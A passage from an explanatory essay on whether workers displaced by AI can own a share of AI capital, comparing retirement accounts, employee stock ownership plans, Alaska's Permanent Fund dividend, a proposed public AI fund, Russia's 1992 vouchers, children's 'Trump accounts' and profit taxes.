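That is less than one might expect after losing C$15,000 a year in wages. Many of the others may have had nothing in a retirement account or used ordinary savings first. Some withdrawals may have been sensible tax planning, because Canadians pay income tax on this money and owe less in a year when they earn little. The figure doesn't show what the savings were invested in or whether investment prices were low at the time.

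American workers usually lose more by withdrawing early. Someone under 59½ generally pays income tax plus a 10% penalty, although people who leave an employer at 55 or later can often avoid the penalty on withdrawals from that employer's plan. If the clerk is 45 and withdraws $20,000, she pays a $2,000 penalty and, at a 12% tax rate, $2,400 in income tax, which leaves her $15,600. If she instead left the $20,000 invested for 20 years at a 5% annual return after inflation, it would grow to about $53,000.

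Balances in 401(k)s, the retirement accounts that employers set up, reached a record in 2025, but withdrawals because of financial hardship also rose for the fourth year in a row, according to data from the investment company Vanguard in *Americans’ 401(k) balances hit record levels in 2025* (McGreevy, 2026). These withdrawals have many causes besides layoffs, but they show that average balances can rise while some savers are drawing down their accounts.

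Being forced to sell investments is especially costly if AI displaces workers before most of its profits come in. A worker who is laid off in 2026 and sells her index fund that year gets no share of the profits from 2036.

### How much of the AI industry can she buy?

Anyone with an ordinary index fund already owns part of the AI industry. Ehsan reported that in March 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia made up 7.58% of SPY, a big fund that tracks the S&P 500. A worker with $50,000 in that fund owned about $3,800 of Nvidia, plus smaller amounts of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

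Until recently, ordinary savers mostly could not buy shares directly in the companies that specialize in AI models. US rules limit most sales of private companies' shares to people who earn over $200,000 a year or have more than $1 million, not counting their home. Savers could still own an indirect stake through index funds that held Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and Amazon and Alphabet both invested in Anthropic.

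Stock market listings are starting to change this. SpaceX, which makes the Grok AI models as well as rockets, had publicly traded shares by October 2026, when International Business Times ran a headline about its stock falling. Anthropic has filed an S-1, the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public, and amended it in November.

Workers can buy shares in an AI company when it lists on the stock market, but at a price that already reflects high expectations. Amazon was worth about $440 million when it listed in 1997, so ordinary investors could own it for nearly all of its growth. Private investors already valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. To grow a hundredfold from there, it would have to be worth $38 trillion, about 31% of the value of all US corporate stock in June 2026.

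Buying only AI shares is also much riskier than buying an index fund. If AI raises profits mainly at the banks and insurers that use it, a fund that held only AI developers would miss gains that an index fund would capture.

### The case for spreading ownership deliberately

Workers can't save $1.5 million in time, so several writers have argued that governments or employers should give them capital or help them acquire it.

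In *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958), the lawyer Louis Kelso and the philosopher Mortimer Adler argued for making many more people owners of capital. They thought machines already did most of the work of production, and that technology would keep increasing capital's contribution relative to labor's. Without wider ownership, they reasoned, a society that distributes income mainly through wages would have to keep inventing jobs or redistributing the income of the people who own the machines.

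Kelso proposed that workers who lacked savings buy shares on credit. A company often borrows to buy a machine and repays the loan out of what the machine earns. Workers would likewise repay their loans out of what the shares earned, without having to give up any wages first.

The British economist James Meade argued in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964) that wages both steer workers to where employers need them and determine how well most families live. Automation can bring these two functions into conflict. If machines reduce the demand for labor, wages may have to fall a long way before everyone finds work, and most of the income then goes to whoever owns the machines. Meade pictured a few immensely rich owners and a mass of poorly paid people working as their butlers and kitchen maids.

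Meade considered four responses. Unions or the government could hold wages up, but that would cause job losses. A welfare state could tax the rich and pay everyone else, but very high tax rates would discourage work and investment. The government could own capital and pay citizens a "social dividend". Or it could spread private property widely, especially by taxing large inheritances, in what he called a property-owning democracy. He thought a country would need some mixture of these, and he valued private property partly because it gives people security and independence.

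Richard Freeman, a labor economist at Harvard, applied this reasoning to robots and software in *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World* (2015). If a worker owns a machine that can do her job, she keeps its earnings and can do something else with her time. If her employer owns it, she has to look for other work, probably at lower pay. Freeman recommended expanding employee ownership and profit sharing.

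A 2026 essay in The New Republic argues on more personal grounds that people should stay in the economy "as owners of the capital that replaced them", because a government check can't restore the identity they got from work. Shares might not restore it either. An index fund that pays $235 a year is unlikely to replace the identity a programmer got from the job, though a real say in how a company uses AI might do more.

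### Owning part of the employer

The most common form of Kelso's idea in the United States is the employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP. Suppose a trust for a company's employees borrows $10 million to buy the company's shares. As the company repays the loan from its earnings over ten years, the shares move into the employees' accounts, usually in proportion to their pay. The employees don't put in any of their own money.

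The United States has about 6,500 employee stock ownership plans, with around 15 million participants, some of whom have left their employer. The plans don't seem to hurt the companies. O'Boyle, Patel and Gonzalez-Mulé (2016) combined 102 samples covering almost 57,000 firms and found that firms with employee ownership tended to perform slightly better. The correlation was only 0.04, so employee ownership explains almost none of the difference in performance between firms.

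One objection to employee ownership is that workers' wages and savings then depend on the same company. In 1994, most of the staff groups at United Airlines accepted nearly $5 billion in lower pay and other concessions in return for 55% of the company's stock. United cut about 20,000 jobs after the attacks of September 2001. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2002, which left the shares almost worthless, so workers who had lost their jobs lost their capital as well.

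Workers displaced by AI might be less likely to see their shares lose value when they lose their jobs. An airline cuts jobs when it is in trouble, but an insurer that replaces its claims department with AI may become more profitable, and its former clerks would gain if they could keep their shares. However, they would own part of the insurer, not the AI developer. If the developer charges the insurer enough to take most of the savings, the clerks' shares won't rise much.

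A laid-off worker can also lose some or all of her shares if she had been with the company for only a few years. She may have to wait for the money from any shares she keeps. If she leaves before retirement, US law lets the plan delay her first payment for about six years and then spread the payments over five more, though many plans pay sooner. A worker laid off at 40 may therefore get no help with her rent from an ESOP that would provide a decent retirement if she left at 62.

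Very few of the workers most at risk could get shares through an employer's plan. An employer that intends to automate a department has little reason to set up a share plan for the staff it is about to dismiss, and applicants whom nobody hires can't join one.

### Owning part of a public fund

A public fund can benefit people regardless of who employed them. The best-known fund that pays citizens directly is Alaska's. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in shares, bonds, property and other assets. Since 1982 nearly every resident, including children, has received a yearly dividend.

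The Alaska Permanent Fund dividend paid each eligible resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. A laid-off Alaskan with a partner and two children would therefore have received $4,000 for the household in 2025, which is useful but far less than a salary.

Jones and Marinescu (2018) found no drop in overall employment from Alaska's dividend, while part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividends began. The results suggest that small payments don't discourage work overall, but they don't show what would happen if the dividend were $30,000.

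Alaska's experience is less reassuring about whether politicians will keep paying the dividends. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for them because falling oil revenue had caused a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court later upheld the veto. In 2025 less than a fifth of the money the state withdrew from the fund went to dividends, and most of the rest paid for ordinary government services. The fund holds roughly $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident, but residents can't sell their part of it or decide how much it pays them.

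The Alaska Permanent Fund can also protect workers from the forced selling that erodes private savings, because nobody has to cash in a share of the fund after a layoff.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much larger plan that would move 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund that pays every American a dividend, according to an essay in The New Republic. Alaska's oil fund is a closer model than Norway's, which the essay uses as its comparison, because Norway's fund supports the government's budget and doesn't send checks to citizens.

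If the companies were worth $4 trillion, the fund would get $2 trillion. Paying out 4% a year would distribute $80 billion, or about $235 for each of 340 million Americans. If the companies became ten times as valuable, the annual dividend would be about $2,350 per person.

Even a public fund that owned all US corporate stock would not pay enough to replace wages. That stock was worth $123.69 trillion in June 2026, so paying out 4% a year would give each American about $14,600. A family of four would get $58,000, but the clerk, if she lives alone, would get less than a quarter of her old salary. AI would have to raise the total value of companies several times over before public ownership could support people who have no other income.

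Existing shareholders, including workers with retirement accounts, would bear the $2 trillion cost. In this example, a portfolio that held all US stocks in proportion to their market value would lose about 1.6% of its value. A worker with $50,000 in such a portfolio would lose about $800 and gain a claim on the fund worth about $5,900. She would lose more than she gained only if she owned more than roughly $364,000 of shares. These figures leave out the possibility that investors would put less money into American AI companies if they expected the government to take half, or that owners would challenge the law in court.

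AI companies have suggested milder versions. In October 2025 Anthropic listed national funds with stakes in AI among the policies governments might consider if the technology severely disrupts the economy. In 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, but it did not settle where the money would come from, whereas Alaska had oil royalties to finance its fund.

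A government that depends partly on AI profits may also regulate AI companies less well. Forcing them to share their technology or lower their prices could help thousands of small businesses, but it would reduce the fund's dividend. Officials may also use a public stake for their own purposes. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, two weeks after President Trump had called for its chief executive to resign. The government holds those shares itself and pays citizens no dividend from them. Norway limits this danger by owning small stakes in thousands of foreign companies.

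### Giving people shares they can sell

Governments can also give citizens shares and let them do what they like with them. Russia tried this in 1992, when it issued almost 150 million vouchers, one for every citizen, each with a face value of 10,000 rubles. People could exchange them for shares in state companies that were being privatized, put them into investment funds, or sell them for cash.

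Many Russians sold their vouchers almost at once. Prices were rising by more than 2,000% a year, wages often arrived late, and few people could judge what a share in a Siberian factory was worth. Company managers and investors with cash bought vouchers in bulk. For much of the program a voucher sold for less than $20, which valued all the vouchers together at under $3 billion. By 2008 Gazprom alone was worth more than $300 billion.

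Russians who didn't sell could still do badly, since some of the voucher funds collapsed or disappeared with their customers' money. Russia in 1992 also had weak courts and little experience with stock markets, so an American program would probably go better. But people who need money will sell an asset if they are allowed to, and laid-off workers are likely to need money. A rule against selling would keep ownership widespread, but the shares would then be useless in an emergency.

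The United States chose the rule against selling for its new children's accounts, called "Trump accounts". Under a tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025, the Treasury puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. The money goes into low-cost funds that track US stocks, and nobody can normally withdraw it before the year the child turns 18. Families and others can add up to $5,000 a year. The accounts could start accepting contributions in July 2026.

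The government's $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 over 18 years at 5% after inflation. Withdrawing 4% a year would give the new adult about $96 annually. If her parents also put in $5,000 every year, she would have about $143,000. The accounts will give a little capital to nearly every child born in these four years, and much more to those whose parents can spare $5,000 a year. A parent who has just lost her job is unlikely to have that much to spare.

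### Would taxes and benefits do the job better?

Many economists would tax companies' profits instead of giving workers or the public a stake in them. The US government takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, so financially it is already rather like a non-voting shareholder with a 21% stake in every company. If AI raises profits, this revenue rises automatically. A higher tax rate would increase the government's share without anyone having to choose investments.

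Taxes also let governments direct money to the people who need it. The hypothetical $80 billion comes to $235 each if it is split among everyone, but about $10,800 each if it is split among the 7.4 million Americans displaced in 2023–2025. The larger payment would substantially help a laid-off clerk, but it would be unemployment insurance rather than ownership, and it would stop when she no longer qualified.

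A grant of capital raises the same choice. Giving each of those 7.4 million workers $50,000 of shares would cost $370 billion. At 4%, a worker who kept the shares would receive $2,000 a year indefinitely. If she spent the capital instead, it would provide $10,000 a year for five years (ignoring returns), which is about what she needs while she retrains or starts a business. Spending the capital is probably better for someone who has just lost her income, even though she would no longer own the shares.

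Borrowing to buy the shares doesn't avoid the cost. If the government borrowed the $370 billion at 4% and the shares returned 6%, only the extra 2%, or $1,000 a year per worker, would be a gain. If share prices crashed, taxpayers would still owe the full $370 billion, but the shares would be worth much less.

The best argument for ownership is that it could be harder to take away than benefits. A new government can cut benefits in its first budget, and voters who depend on taxes from a few very powerful companies may have less influence than those companies. Meade's worry about high tax rates also matters more as labor's share of income falls and more people need support. But the argument that ownership is harder to take away is stronger for shares in a person's own name than for a public fund, whose payments politicians can still cut, as Alaska's governor did in 2016.

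The case for owning AI capital is stronger outside the United States. A country whose workers lose jobs to an American company's AI can't easily tax that company's profits, but it can buy the company's shares, as Norway does. Poor countries would find this difficult, since they have little money to invest and more urgent uses for it.

### What a worker laid off in 2026 would get

| Scheme | Status in late 2026 | For a worker displaced now |
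|---|---|---|
| Her own retirement account | Exists | Whatever she has saved, often less a tax penalty |
| Employee stock ownership plan | Exists at some employers | Her vested shares, possibly years later |
| Alaska's dividend | Exists | $1,000 in 2025, if she lived in Alaska |
| Children's investment accounts | Law | Nothing for her; $1,000 for a child born in 2025–2028 |
| Sanders's AI fund | Proposal | A dividend, if Congress passes it |
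| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Proposal | Unclear, because it has no agreed funding |

No existing scheme gives people capital because they have lost a job. Of the proposals, Sanders's could reach displaced workers fastest, since it would take over existing shares rather than build up a fund over decades. But it would face the most opposition, and the first dividends would probably be small.

Private savings could do more for older workers than any of these. A claims manager laid off at 58 with $400,000 in her retirement account can draw 4%, or $16,000 a year, without touching the capital, which would cover the pay cut from a $60,000 job to a $45,000 one. She usually avoids the early-withdrawal penalty if she takes the money from her last employer's plan. A 30-year-old colleague with $15,000 saved would get only $600 a year. The first children to receive $1,000 from the Treasury can't spend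 it until 2043.
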